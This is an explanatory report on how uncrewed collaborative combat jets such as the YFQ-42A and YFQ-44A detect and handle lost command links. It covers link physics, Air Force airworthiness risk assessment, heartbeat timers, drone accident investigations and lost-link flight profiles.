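# Certifying what uncrewed combat jets do when their command links fail

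## Uncrewed combat jets, their command links and how they are certified

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that fights alongside crewed fighters. A human supervisor, often the pilot of one of those fighters, gives it high-level orders such as "patrol this area", and onboard software flies the aircraft to carry them out. The orders travel over a command link, a radio or satellite connection that also sends back the aircraft's position and status. Links sometimes fail by accident, and an enemy will try to break them. When a link fails, the jet must follow rules already stored on board, called its contingency logic. Before the jet flies, a military airworthiness authority must find the whole aircraft, including these rules, safe enough for its intended use.

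### The American program in December 2026

Most public information comes from the United States. In November 2022, four generals made the case for uncrewed collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) in the U.S. Air Force's *Senior Leaders hold Background Briefing on Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2022). They said China was fielding advanced fighters in large numbers, and the Air Force wanted more aircraft than it could afford if all of them were crewed. Major General Scott Jobe called this "affordable mass". He also described the CCA as an extension of a crewed jet such as the F-22 that a commander could send where the risk to a pilot would be too high. Jobe said the attributes the service had already drafted for the aircraft, including communications, were classified.

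The first phase of the program, Increment 1, produced two designs: the General Atomics YFQ-42A Vengeance and the Anduril YFQ-44A Fury. (The Y marks a prototype; the production aircraft are the FQ-42 and FQ-44.) D'Urso (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*, reports that the Air Force ordered both into production in June 2026 and bought the mission software under separate contracts. Press reports differ on the number of software firms. Ryan (2026), in *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*, gives six, while Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* describes a continuing competition with "three other firms". Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, reports that by September the Air Force was planning for at least 500 CCAs by 2032, more than it had recently stated.

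Testing continued after a crash in April 2026. In July a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a digital target, and the U.S. Air Force (2026) stressed that humans kept oversight of the weapon's release. In early October an F-22 pilot sent tactical orders to a single YFQ-44A in flight, and the drone's software carried out the maneuvers and some simulated combat tasks (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). Crewed fighters had flown beside both types over the summer without controlling them. In November CCAs flew in formation and practiced long-range air combat tactics using Hivemind, Shield AI's software package (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

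On 30 November the Air Force announced that a YFQ-42A had launched an AIM-120 too, this time from an internal weapons bay. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, quotes the service as saying that earlier flights carried inert weapons to check the aircraft's handling, its data link with the weapon, and whether it carried out its operator's commands precisely. Turkey's Kızılelma and Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which are comparable jets, have also fired air-to-air missiles in tests.

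### One order by radio and by satellite

The clearest public accounts of the command link come from flights with a stand-in, the MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone. On 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot took control of one over a Nevada test range, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). The pilot entered an order on a tablet, and it passed through a computing module called GRACE, which is meant to make it easier to add new software to the F-22, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. L3Harris supplied the BANSHEE tactical data links and the Pantera software-defined radios (radios whose signal format engineers can change in code), according to Australian Aviation's *US Air Force demonstrates manned-unmanned teaming capabilities*. The drone's radio received the order and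 its autonomy software acted on it.

This is a line-of-sight link, and its weak points follow from general radio engineering. A fault can occur before anything reaches the air: if the tablet or the computing module freezes, the order never leaves the cockpit, though the radios at both ends may be working perfectly. The next limit is the curve of the Earth. In kilometers, the greatest distance at which two antennas can reach each other is roughly

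d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are their heights in meters. Two jets at 10,000 meters can be about 820 kilometers apart. If one of them descends to 300 meters to hide from radar, the figure falls to about 480, and a mountain can cut it much further. A banking aircraft can also put its own wing or fuselage between its antenna and the other jet.

Jamming can also disrupt the link by drowning the signal in noise. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so the signal from a jammer 25 kilometers from the drone arrives sixteen times as strong as the signal from an equally powerful fighter radio 100 kilometers away. Directional antennas and jam-resistant signal formats offset some of that disadvantage, but the disadvantage grows as a CCA flies ahead of its fighter toward the enemy.

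A satellite removes the horizon problem. In a test that General Atomics announced in May 2026, a pilot sat in an F-35 on the ground and sent orders from a tablet to an airborne MQ-20. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*, the orders, which included tactical maneuvers and changes to the drone's coordinates, went up to a satellite in low Earth orbit and down to the drone, which sent back responses and its location, altitude and velocity. Because the fighter was parked, the test did not show how well the same path would work for a fighter that is maneuvering.

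The longer route, through satellites, can fail at more points. A satellite in low orbit crosses the sky in minutes, so the connection must pass from one satellite to the next without a gap. The drone's antenna needs a clear view upward, which a steep bank can block. Some satellite networks send traffic through ground stations, which an enemy can attack or disrupt, and interference with one satellite can affect every aircraft using it.

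On either route, the outgoing and return signals can fail separately. If only the return signal fails, the drone still responds to commands, but the pilot can no longer see where it is. Losing only the outgoing signal leaves the pilot able to watch the drone but not control it.

A CCA may also have more than one supervisor. Briefing slides in the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* show maintenance personnel launching the jet, command centers monitoring it worldwide, several kinds of aircraft able to take tactical command, and air traffic control or the jet's own autonomy managing its flight near the airfield. A jet that has lost its link to a fighter may therefore still be in touch with a command center. The aircraft declares lost link when the command link has been unusable for longer than a set time, so any rule for declaring it must specify which of these connections count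 as the command link.

### Why a Reaper is a poor guide

A pilot and a sensor operator in a ground station remotely fly the MQ-9 Reaper, the best-known armed drone, usually through a satellite about 36,000 kilometers up. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to the satellite and back down, so the crew waits at least half a second to see the result of any command. In its slides, the U.S. Air Force uses the label "Direct Aircraft Control" for remotely piloted aircraft like the Reaper and "Intent-based Commands and Monitoring" for CCAs.

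The difference is one of degree, since a Reaper has an autopilot and can follow a preloaded route without its crew. But its mission largely stops when the link fails, because the crew can no longer see through its cameras or make decisions for it. A CCA that loses its link still has its last order and software that can pursue it. In February 2026, a YFQ-42A flew for more than four hours using Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software, which carried out commands from a ground operator (Military Times, 2026). The designers of the Reaper's lost-link behavior mostly had to bring the aircraft home, but a CCA's designers must also decide how much of the mission it should continue without a link.

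### Two bodies of software

That decision falls between two kinds of software. Flight-critical software keeps the aircraft flying safely by moving the control surfaces, running the engine and holding the jet within its structural limits. Airworthiness authorities examine it most closely. Mission autonomy chooses tactics, routes and sensor use, and it sometimes includes learned components, which engineers train on data instead of programming rule by rule. Usually, mission autonomy sends a request for a heading, a speed or a point to reach, and the flight-critical software carries it out if it is safe.

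The Air Force keeps mission autonomy replaceable through a government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). It sets out how mission software connects to an aircraft, so that one company's software can run on another company's jet. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* reports that RTX Collins was testing its software on the YFQ-42 and Shield AI was testing its own on the YFQ-44. U.S. Air Force slides list "Software sold separately" among the program's lessons and report that Anduril's own mission software has also flown on a CCA.

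Separating the two bodies of software is meant to make updates faster. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the purchase of fighters and advanced aircraft, said the Air Force wants to put the best algorithms on any compliant aircraft, whoever wrote them. Airworthiness rules can slow this down. The 2022 airworthiness instruction, which the Department of the Air Force (2024) later amended, covers any change to the form, fit, function or interface of software in service. A list of bulletins from the U.S. Air Force includes one for deciding whether a change affects airworthiness. A new tactic can in principle pass that test quickly if the software is separated well enough that the tactic can't alter how the jet flies home after a failure.

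Contingency logic needs information from both the flight-critical and the mission software to choose safely. Suppose the link fails while a CCA is on its way to a patrol area with two missiles aboard. The flight-critical side has the fuel state, the terrain and the approved route home. The mission side has the last order, the positions of other friendly aircraft and the enemy radars that may now cover the approved route. Engineers could put the logic wholly on the flight-critical side, where it would be stable and easier to verify but might send the jet over a missile battery. If they put it on the mission side, it would have the tactical information, but they would have to check after every software update that the aircraft still comes home. A mixed design needs a firm rule about which side takes precedence when their outputs conflict. The Air Force's release on A-GRA mentions neither flight-critical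 software nor contingency logic, and where the logic sits on the FQ-42 and FQ-44 is not public.

### How an aircraft gets permission to fly

Airworthiness certification is a military authority's finding that an aircraft in a stated configuration can fly safely within stated limits. The Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2025), the governing policy, defines airworthiness as the property of a configuration "to safely attain, sustain, and complete flight in accordance with approved usage limits". It applies the term to an "air system", which includes the control station, communications and weapons as well as the aircraft, so the authority must also judge the command link.

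The process begins with a plan and a certification basis, which is the agreed list of criteria for that aircraft. For American military aircraft, the criteria come mainly from MIL-HDBK-516C, a handbook the Air Force maintains for the whole Defense Department. Dayton Aerospace, a consultancy, lists a November 2024 change notice for the handbook in its public document library. The program office then gathers evidence that the design meets each criterion, and engineers under the Technical Airworthiness Authority, an official independent of the program, assess that evidence.

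Some criteria will go unmet. The U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness (AW) Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2017) gives the example of a program that can't show that a modification keeps electrical wiring apart from hydraulic lines. The unmet criterion indicates a hazard, wires near flammable fluid, which could cause a mishap, an uncontrolled fire. If the program doesn't fix the design, it must estimate the remaining risk and find an official with enough authority to accept it.

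Only then can the authority issue one of two approvals. A Military Type Certificate states that the design substantially complies with its certification basis, and another U.S. Air Force bulletin advises programs to obtain one before dedicated operational testing. A Military Flight Release lets an aircraft fly earlier, under restrictions. An approval affirms that somebody assessed the aircraft against the required standards and that the proper official accepted the remaining risk, as the U.S. Air Force training slides *Fundamentals of USAF Airworthiness Process* explain. It does not guarantee that nothing will go wrong.

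The Air Force has been speeding up this process. Under a 2024 Department of the Air Force memorandum, major programs seek a single acceptance of design risks before first flight instead of several during testing, and the test organization handles the risks of the tests themselves. The service reissued its full airworthiness instruction in June 2025, and the Air Force Test Center has since let its own delegated engineers issue flight releases for modifications that comply with the handbook. In its slides, the U.S. Air Force promises "Tailored Airworthiness" and "Risk tolerant flight test" for CCAs but doesn't list which criteria the tailoring changed.

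### Severity and probability

Accepting a risk requires a way to measure it. The Air Force combines how bad a mishap would be with how likely it is in one flying hour or one sortie. The U.S. Air Force bulletin uses four grades of severity:

- Catastrophic: a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more.
- Critical: a permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
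- Marginal: an injury that costs at least one working day, reversible moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- Negligible: anything smaller.

Losing an uncrewed jet worth more than $10 million therefore counts as catastrophic even if it crashes in an empty desert. The matrix below gives each combination a code from 1 (worst) to 20.

| Probability per flying hour | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
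|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 1,000 or more | 1 High | 3 High | 7 Serious | 13 Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000 | 2 High | 5 High | 9 Serious | 16 Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 10,000 | 4 High | 6 Serious | 11 Medium | 18 Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million up to 1 in 100,000 | 8 Serious | 10 Medium | 14 Medium | 19 Low |
| Improbable: below 1 in a million | 12 Medium | 15 Medium | 17 Medium | 20 Low |

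The program manager can accept a medium risk. The program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, decides whether to accept a serious risk, and the service's top acquisition official decides whether to accept a high one.

The number of aircraft lost at a given hourly risk depends on how many hours are flown. The bulletin gives the example of a hazard that destroys an aircraft once in 100,000 flying hours. A test program of 100 hours has about a one in a thousand chance of losing a jet to it, while a fleet that flies 100,000 hours a year would lose an average of one jet a year.

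The risk of losing an aircraft after a lost link is the rate at which the link fails multiplied by the chance that the contingency logic then fails to save the aircraft. In an invented example, if a CCA loses its link once in 100 flying hours and the logic fails to save the jet in one of every 20,000 such events, the risk is one in two million per flying hour. That is classed as improbable (code 12), and a program manager can accept it. If an enemy jams the link once an hour, the same jet with the same software has a risk of one in 20,000 per flying hour. That is classed as occasional (code 4), and the top acquisition official decides whether to accept it.

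Whether the risk ever reaches that official depends on the approved usage limits. Under the bulletin, program risk assessments cover only operation within the aircraft's design envelope. Outside it, operators use their own risk process, though repeated flights there mean the aircraft needs a new assessment. The Department of the Air Force policy also lets commanders fly missions when a timely assessment or approval isn't feasible, provided they take prudent steps to reduce the risk. If the approved limits for a CCA assume occasional link dropouts, a commander may accept the risk of heavy wartime jamming without any airworthiness engineer having assessed it.

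## How an aircraft decides that its link is lost

Onboard software has to infer that a link is lost from expected messages that don't arrive, because no sensor detects the loss directly. The clearest public definitions are in *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), a set of standards for remotely piloted aircraft from ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency. The standards became applicable on 26 November 2026. These civil rules assume that a pilot steers the aircraft from a ground station, but the three states they define would fit a CCA too. In the nominal state, the link is good enough to manage the flight safely. When it no longer is, the aircraft enters a decision state. From there it either returns to the nominal state or, once a timer reaches a set limit, enters the lost link state. The time limits for the FQ-42 and FQ-44 are not public.

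### Heartbeats and timers

An aircraft usually monitors its link through a heartbeat, a short status message that the supervisor's equipment sends at a fixed interval whether or not it has an order to pass on. Each heartbeat that arrives intact resets a timer on the aircraft to zero. If the heartbeats stop, the timer runs until it reaches the threshold. *DesCert* (2022), a research paper on designing software for certification, gives the example of a small drone that treats its ground station as out of contact after three seconds without a heartbeat.

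A heartbeat tests the whole chain only if the software on the pilot's tablet generates it. If the fighter's radio generates it instead, the link will look healthy even when the tablet has frozen.

The radio can give an earlier warning. *Mobility Support for Cellular Connected Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) explains that a device in a 4G mobile network regularly measures the quality of a reference signal from the base station. The device counts the readings that fall below a threshold, starts a timer when the count indicates a problem, and declares the radio link failed if the timer expires. It also declares a failure if it has resent the same data the maximum number of times. Military data links use other signal formats but can use the same combination of threshold, count and timer.

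Occasional lost messages seldom make a timer declare the link lost. *A Vertical Look at UAV Connectivity in the Wild* (2026) reports that when a drone used a 4G network and the Starlink satellite network at the same time, each lost less than 1 percent of its data packets. If a supervisor sends one heartbeat a second and 1 percent are lost independently, three in a row will be lost about once in 280 flying hours. But real losses come in bursts, because a ridge or a banked wing blocks every message for as long as it is in the way. The threshold therefore depends mostly on how long dropouts last.

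### Choosing the threshold

A jet that declares its link lost after a short loss of signal will abandon its mission over dropouts that would have ended by themselves, but waiting longer leaves it flying on an old order with nobody able to correct it.

Pang, Kendall and Clarke (2025), in *The Reliability of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Performance under Aeronautical Communication Uncertainties*, model a link as a switch that flips between on and off, with exponentially distributed times in each state. That means a dropout that has already lasted ten seconds is no more likely to end in the next second than one that has just begun. If there are n dropouts an hour with an average length of m seconds, the number that outlast a threshold of T seconds is

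false declarations per hour = n × e^(−T/m)

If a hypothetical link dropped out 30 times an hour, for 2 seconds on average, a 10-second threshold would produce about one false declaration of a lost link every five hours. A 30-second threshold would produce about one every 110,000 hours, but the jet would fly farther before reacting. At 250 meters per second, it would cover 2.5 kilometers with the 10-second threshold and 7.5 kilometers with the 30-second one.

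The longer threshold's apparent advantage is very sensitive to the assumptions. If the average dropout lasts 5 seconds instead of 2, the 30-second threshold produces a false declaration about every 13 hours. The exponential curve also leaves out rare, long interruptions. In ground tests of drone links, *Multi-Connectivity for UAVs* (2026) found that a radio mesh and a private 5G network each reconnected within a few seconds, while a satellite link took a few minutes. If one dropout in a thousand forces a reconnection that takes minutes, those dropouts alone cause the jet in the example to make a false declaration about every 33 hours, whether the threshold is 10 seconds or 30.

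In civil proposals, how long an aircraft waits before declaring its link lost depends on the phase of flight. *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, by Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, cites a 2020 ICAO working paper with defaults of 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport and 240 seconds elsewhere. An airliner-like drone on a filed route can wait four minutes because air traffic controllers know where it is going. A combat jet at 250 meters per second would cover 60 kilometers in that time, possibly toward an enemy missile battery.

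All of this treats dropouts as accidents, but an enemy with a jammer chooses when each one starts and how long it lasts, so there is no average to measure in advance. If the jet declares its link lost after 30 seconds without contact, 31 seconds of jamming triggers the declaration every time. An enemy who wants to disrupt contact without triggering the jet's contingency logic can jam for 29 seconds, stop for one, and start again. If a heartbeat gets through in each gap, the jet never declares the link lost, even though the link is usable for only two minutes in every hour. Keeping the threshold secret helps only until the enemy has jammed a few jets and timed how long they take to turn away.

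Engineers could add a rule that declares lost link when, for example, the link has worked for less than half of the past two minutes. The aircraft would then respond to the on-off jammer, but an enemy could still jam for slightly less than half the time without triggering the rule, and could choose the seconds that matter most, such as when the pilot is trying to call off an attack. A low rate of false declarations in peacetime testing is therefore weak evidence of how the timer will behave under attack.

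### Accepting a link that comes back

The rule for leaving lost-link mode can be as dangerous as the rule for entering it. On 22 August 2023, an MQ-9 Reaper touched down normally at Kanoya Air Base in Japan. According to the U.S. Air Force accident report, the uplink that carries commands to the aircraft failed three seconds later. After a short "arming time", the Reaper's lost-link logic applied full power and lifted the aircraft off the runway nine seconds after the failure. The uplink returned six seconds later.

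When a Reaper regains its uplink, all its lost-link logic resets at once. In one accident, a Reaper lost its uplink while the pilot was landing it by hand, and it began an automatic climb. Because the pilot had been flying manually, when the uplink returned the engine immediately matched the throttle lever in the ground station, which was still at idle. The aircraft stalled and hit the runway, a loss of $21.5 million. The procedure called for the crew to match the lever to the automatic climb or switch off the ground transmitter, but they had only seconds to do either.

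ICAO requires a deliberate action by the remote pilot before an aircraft can leave the lost state. Under that rule, the Reaper would have kept climbing until the crew chose to take it back. A CCA has no throttle lever in the fighter's cockpit, but it could receive a stale order. If the fighter's radio stores the message "turn north" during a four-minute dropout and sends it when the link returns, north may by then be the wrong direction. A carefully designed aircraft would check that the message comes from an authorized supervisor, that its time stamp is recent, and that the link has stayed up for some minimum period, then wait for the supervisor to confirm the next order. The drone in *DesCert* must hold its connection for five unbroken seconds, and after a third failure it treats the link as unreliable and goes home.

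### When only half of the link works

An aircraft can detect a lost uplink by itself, because the supervisor's heartbeats stop arriving. It cannot detect a lost downlink this way, since its transmitter may be working while nobody receives the signal. It can find out only if the heartbeats acknowledge the last status message the supervisor received.

The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017) describes a Predator, an older, smaller relative of the Reaper, that crashed in March 2016 because its crew misread a one-way loss of the link. The pilot's workstation froze and the link failed in both directions. When the crew moved control to the neighboring workstation, the link came back in both directions for five to seven seconds, and they saw the aircraft flying its emergency route. Then the screens went dead again, and the crew assumed the Predator was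 still on its way home.

The uplink had come back without the downlink. The second workstation had been set up for the sensor operator, and its camera zoom lever, which now controlled the throttle, was at idle. The aircraft left its emergency route, turned back to its old heading and descended into the ground while the crew were still troubleshooting. The investigator blamed the lack of any clear sign that commands were still getting through.

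An aircraft that tracked acknowledgments could have declared lost link and ignored the idle command. In combat, though, a supervisor who receives no data from the jet may still be able to order it home, and under that policy the jet would ignore the order. As a compromise, the jet could accept only a short list of safe orders, such as "return" or "stop the attack", when the downlink has failed.

The position of a jammer also affects which half of the link fails. A jammer near the drone may block only the uplink, if the fighter's receiver is far enough from the jammer to still pick up the drone's signal. The drone can then still report the loss.

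### A link that is too slow

A link can also deliver every message too late to be useful. ICAO counts excessive delay as an interruption, along with lost or corrupted data. The aircraft can detect delay by sending a numbered message and timing how long the reply takes, which doesn't require a clock shared with the supervisor.

The delay a remote pilot can tolerate depends on the task. Pang and colleagues describe earlier simulator experiments in which fighter pilots fought one-on-one dogfights by remote control. Their performance began to suffer at a delay of 0.25 seconds and deteriorated severely above 1.25 seconds. Pang and colleagues then ran many simulated flights in which a remotely controlled F-16 had to reach two points in order, varying both the delay and the share of time the link was available. Success fell as delay grew or availability dropped. At certain delays the aircraft circled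 a point endlessly even though the link never dropped, and a slightly longer or shorter delay could prevent this.

Recent satellite links are fast enough for most purposes when they work. The Starlink connection in *A Vertical Look at UAV Connectivity in the Wild* returned 95 percent of messages in under 50 milliseconds, and the satellite link in *Multi-Connectivity for UAVs* took 150 to 200 milliseconds on the ground. Those tests used small drones and commercial networks, with no enemy jamming.

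A CCA flies itself, so a delay of several seconds may not matter for an order to patrol an area. It matters much more for an exchange in which the pilot looks at a target and approves or refuses an attack. The British Civil Aviation Authority's *C2 Link policy concept for SAIL 1 to 3 consultation* (2025) lists measures of link performance that separate these cases. Availability is the chance that an exchange can start when someone needs it. Continuity is the chance that an exchange, once started, finishes in time. In the model that Pang and colleagues use, these are

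availability = average time on ÷ (average time on + average time off)

continuity = e^(−length of exchange ÷ average time on)

In the invented example above, the link is on for an average of 118 seconds between 2-second dropouts. It is available 98.3 percent of the time, but an exchange that needs ten unbroken seconds has about an 8 percent chance of being interrupted. One threshold for the whole link would not account for that difference, so a CCA may need a stricter test for some orders than for others.

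### When the supervisor is gone

If an enemy shoots down the supervising fighter, its heartbeats stop reaching the drone, just as they would if a radio had broken. Heartbeats can also continue when nobody is supervising, because a fighter whose pilot is unconscious can go on sending them automatically until it crashes. Designers could require the pilot to press a button every few minutes, as some train drivers must, but a pilot in a dogfight may well miss the prompt.

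With a second connection to the drone, a command center that knows the fighter is gone could tell the drone, then take control of it or assign it to another fighter. Without that connection, the drone needs a list of permitted successors and a rule for when one of them may claim control. Whether the American CCAs carry such a list is not public.

Planned handovers also carry risks. ICAO allows a handover to begin only if the receiving station confirms that its link to the aircraft is good enough. That check does not cover the settings at the new station. In April 2006 a Predator B, the type that became the Reaper, crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after its pilot switched control from one console to another without following the checklist. The NTSB, the American accident investigator, found that switching consoles had shut the fuel valve.

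For a CCA, the two supervisors' orders correspond to those console settings. The drone needs rules for which supervisor's heartbeat restarts the timer, which orders stay in force after a handover, and who has control if the new supervisor's link fails partway through. A simple rule keeps the old supervisor in charge until the new one has received the drone's current status and acknowledged it.

### Working out the cause

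The right response may depend on why the link failed. A jet behind a mountain could wait a minute, while a jet under attack may need to leave. The table below, based on general radio engineering, lists what onboard equipment can measure in each case.

| Cause | Evidence available on the aircraft | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain or the horizon | Signal fades, background noise stays normal, and a stored map shows an obstacle | A supervisor shot down behind the same ridge |
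| The jet's own wing or body | Signal drops in a bank and returns in level flight | A loose antenna cable |
| Equipment failure on the jet | A self-test fails, or every link through one unit fails together | Strong jamming across several bands |
| Failure at the supervisor's end | Signal stops suddenly and noise stays normal | Loss of the supervisor, or radio silence |
| Noise jamming | Noise rises while messages fail | A friendly radio or radar on the same frequency |
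| Ordered radio silence | Signal stops at a time given in the mission plan | Any failure during the planned silence |

Terrain is the easiest cause of link loss to predict. NASA flight-tested prototype control radios that linked an aircraft to a ground station, and Kachmar compared signal strength with the aircraft's position and the terrain blocking its line of sight. A drone that knows its own position and its supervisor's can make the same comparison in flight. But the supervisor's last reported position becomes less reliable the longer the drone goes without an update.

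Investigators cannot always identify other causes, even with months to work and a laboratory. After the Kanoya crash, tests found a damaged antenna cable on the Reaper, degraded fiber-optic connections on the ground and a misaligned ground terminal, but the manufacturer could not determine how the uplink had come back. Another Predator disappeared in September 2017. Air Force Times' *Predator drone crashed after signal loss, report says* (2019) reports that its satellite link failed about a minute after a new crew took over. Investigators never found the wreckage or learned why the link had failed.

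A jet with a 30-second threshold has far less information, so a safer design allows for the possibility that its diagnosis is wrong. The jet might extend the timer when the map predicts a short blockage, but only up to a fixed limit. Otherwise an enemy could wait for the jet to pass behind a hill, start jamming there, and gain extra time before the jet declares its link lost.

### Planned radio silence

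Sometimes the supervisor stops transmitting on purpose, because an enemy can locate a fighter by its radio signals. The Predator could not distinguish this deliberate silence from a failure. In the 2016 accident, a satellite station briefly muted the link, and the U.S. Air Force report notes that muting cuts off the uplink and forces the aircraft into its emergency mission. Muting would have been the right action for that crew, and their lost-link checklist called for it, but their frozen workstation prevented them from doing it.

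A CCA that returned to base whenever its supervising fighter stopped transmitting would be of little use on a stealthy mission. The supervisor would have to announce the silence in advance, giving a start time, a latest end time and an order to follow during the silence. The CCA would then pause its lost-link timer until the latest end time had passed. Because a false announcement would disable the CCA's main defense against losing its supervisor, the CCA would need to authenticate the announcement at least as strictly as any other order.

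During the silence, the drone can't tell whether its supervisor is still there. If the planned silence lasts 20 minutes and the enemy shoots down the fighter in the first minute, a drone flying at 250 meters per second could travel another 285 kilometers before its timer starts. Planners can shorten the silence, or use a distant aircraft or satellite as a relay to send the heartbeats while the fighter stays quiet. The drone can receive those heartbeats without transmitting, but they show only that the relay is working unless the relay can independently confirm that the fighter is still flying.

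## What the aircraft does after the link is lost

Once the timer runs out, the aircraft declares lost link and starts its lost-link profile, which consists of the route, altitudes, holding points and landing site that planners loaded before takeoff or sent up during flight. The profiles of the FQ-42 and FQ-44 are not public. One of the fullest public descriptions of a real profile is almost twenty years old and concerns a Predator B that U.S. Customs and Border Protection flew along the Mexican border.

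According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), that aircraft would first turn to a preset heading, go to full power and climb for 51 seconds. It skipped this step if it was already near or above its lost-link altitude. Next it flew to a point 2.5 nautical miles away along the same heading. Once it had reached both the point and the altitude, or after 30 minutes if it hadn't, it followed a path of preset points until the link came back. It could not land without a pilot, so if the link stayed down, it flew until its fuel ran out and crashed somewhere along the path.

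A jet that can land by itself has more choices. The table gives a general sequence, though an aircraft may skip steps or change their order.

| Step | What starts it | Data the aircraft needs |
|---|---|---|
| Continue on the current route | Lost link declared | Last order, fuel, airspace ahead |
| Climb or turn to regain the link | A short wait ends without contact | Terrain, supervisor's last position, nearby aircraft, known enemy radars |
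| Hold | Arrival at the holding point | Fuel, wind, airspace limits |
| Fly the set route home | Holding time ends, or fuel falls to a preset level | Route, weather, times when each stretch of airspace is open |
| Divert | The base is closed or out of reach | Distance, weather and runway state at each alternate |
| Land without help | Arrival at the start of the approach | Precise position and height, wind, runway state |
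| End the flight | No runway is in reach, or the aircraft cannot stay inside its permitted area | Location of people on the ground |

Every step also depends on the aircraft estimating its position correctly, but an enemy may be jamming or falsifying the signals it uses to do so.

### The first minutes

An aircraft that turns the moment it loses its link may surprise everyone around it. Sakakeeny and colleagues describe a concept that Cavan Solutions prepared in 2020 for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The aircraft first sets its transponder, the device that answers air traffic radar, to 7400, the code for a lost link. It generally continues on its route for a set time so that controllers can move other traffic out of its way. It then holds, diverts or carries on to its destination.

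A CCA flying toward the enemy has less time to spare, because each minute of waiting takes it about 15 kilometers closer.

Climbing helps if the horizon or a ridge is blocking the signal. A jet that climbs from 300 meters to 3,000 extends its radio range to a fighter at 10,000 meters from about 480 kilometers to about 640. Climbing won't help if the radio has failed, and it may expose the jet to the radars it had descended to avoid. If a jammer is blocking the signal, turning away is usually better because it takes the jet farther from the jammer.

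If neither works, the jet can hold, which gives people time to fix the problem. Under the FAA's authorization for the border flights, the Predator B was to hold for 30 minutes at one point, then move to the next point toward its airfield and hold again. A fixed holding point is simpler to plan, but the aircraft burns fuel there without getting closer to a runway.

### How waiting uses up the way home

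Take an invented jet that loses its link 600 kilometers from base with 1,500 kilograms of fuel. It burns 20 kilograms a minute in cruise and 10 while holding, and it must keep 200 for the approach and landing. The longest it can hold is

holding time = (F − R − b × d ÷ v) ÷ h

where F is the fuel aboard, R the reserve, b the cruise burn rate, d the distance home, v the speed over the ground and h the burn rate in the hold.

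In still air the jet covers 15 kilometers a minute, so the trip home takes 40 minutes and 800 kilograms of fuel. That leaves 500 kilograms, enough to hold for 50 minutes. A headwind of 50 meters per second cuts the jet's ground speed to 12 kilometers a minute. The trip then takes 50 minutes and 1,000 kilograms, and the jet can hold for 30 minutes.

Suppose the planners expected still air and wrote a one-hour hold into the profile, accepting that the jet would land with half its reserve. In the headwind, the jet leaves the hold with 900 kilograms of fuel, enough for 45 minutes of flight, and runs out 60 kilometers short of the runway, even though all its software worked as written.

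A second base 300 kilometers away would have saved the jet, even into the same wind. The jet would need 500 kilograms of fuel to get there plus its reserve, and it could hold for up to 80 minutes before losing that option too. So a better rule than holding for a fixed hour is to leave when the fuel falls to the amount needed for the preferred base, and to recalculate that amount throughout the hold. The jet can measure the wind where it is by comparing its airspeed with its ground speed, but planners need to allow a margin for the wind along the route home, which it can't measure.

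Other steps in the profile use the same fuel. A climb that burns an extra 100 kilograms shortens the available holding time by ten minutes. Jamming can cut off a whole formation at once, which sends several jets to the same base. If four arrive together and land three minutes apart, the last one waits nine minutes and burns 90 kilograms, nearly half its reserve. The jets also need separate holding points or altitudes, or the contingency logic will send them all into the same airspace.

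### Landing without help

Most crewed aircraft land only if the pilot sees the runway in time. The exception is the strictest category of instrument landing, in which radio beams guide the aircraft all the way down. Sakakeeny and colleagues assumed that a civil cargo drone would need this category, but noted that no landing system had yet been certified for routine uncrewed use. A military authority can approve other methods, such as satellite navigation or cameras, but without a link nobody can alert the jet to a truck on the runway.

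The right response to a lost link also changes within seconds during a landing. An aircraft just above the runway can apply power and climb away, but once it is on the ground and slowing down, it may not have the speed or the room to take off again. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION REPORT RELEASED* describes a Reaper that lost its uplink while rolling out after touchdown in Kuwait in September 2020, because another crew's transmitter was on the same frequency. The aircraft began an uncontrolled left turn, and its lost-link procedure called for full power and a takeoff. It left the runway, and the loss was about $42 million. The Reaper at Kanoya three years later also applied full power after touching down. A safer design would check whether the wheels are on the ground, how fast the aircraft is moving and how much runway remains, and it would brake below some speed.

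### What civil guidance standardizes

Civil regulators mostly want a lost-link aircraft to be predictable. RTCA's *Guidance Material* (2023), known as DO-400, is the main American attempt at a common procedure. RTCA is a standards organization whose committees draw members from industry and government. DO-400 covers uncrewed aircraft flying under instrument flight rules, which means in contact with air traffic control. It lists actions for the aircraft, the remote pilot and the controller in each of eight phases, from preflight to post-flight.

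As Sakakeeny and colleagues paraphrase the rules, an arriving aircraft that loses its link continues to the last point to which controllers cleared it. If it is already on a published arrival route, it completes that route. It then flies to the start of the instrument approach named in its flight plan, follows the published approach and lands. Controllers can work out these steps from documents they already have.

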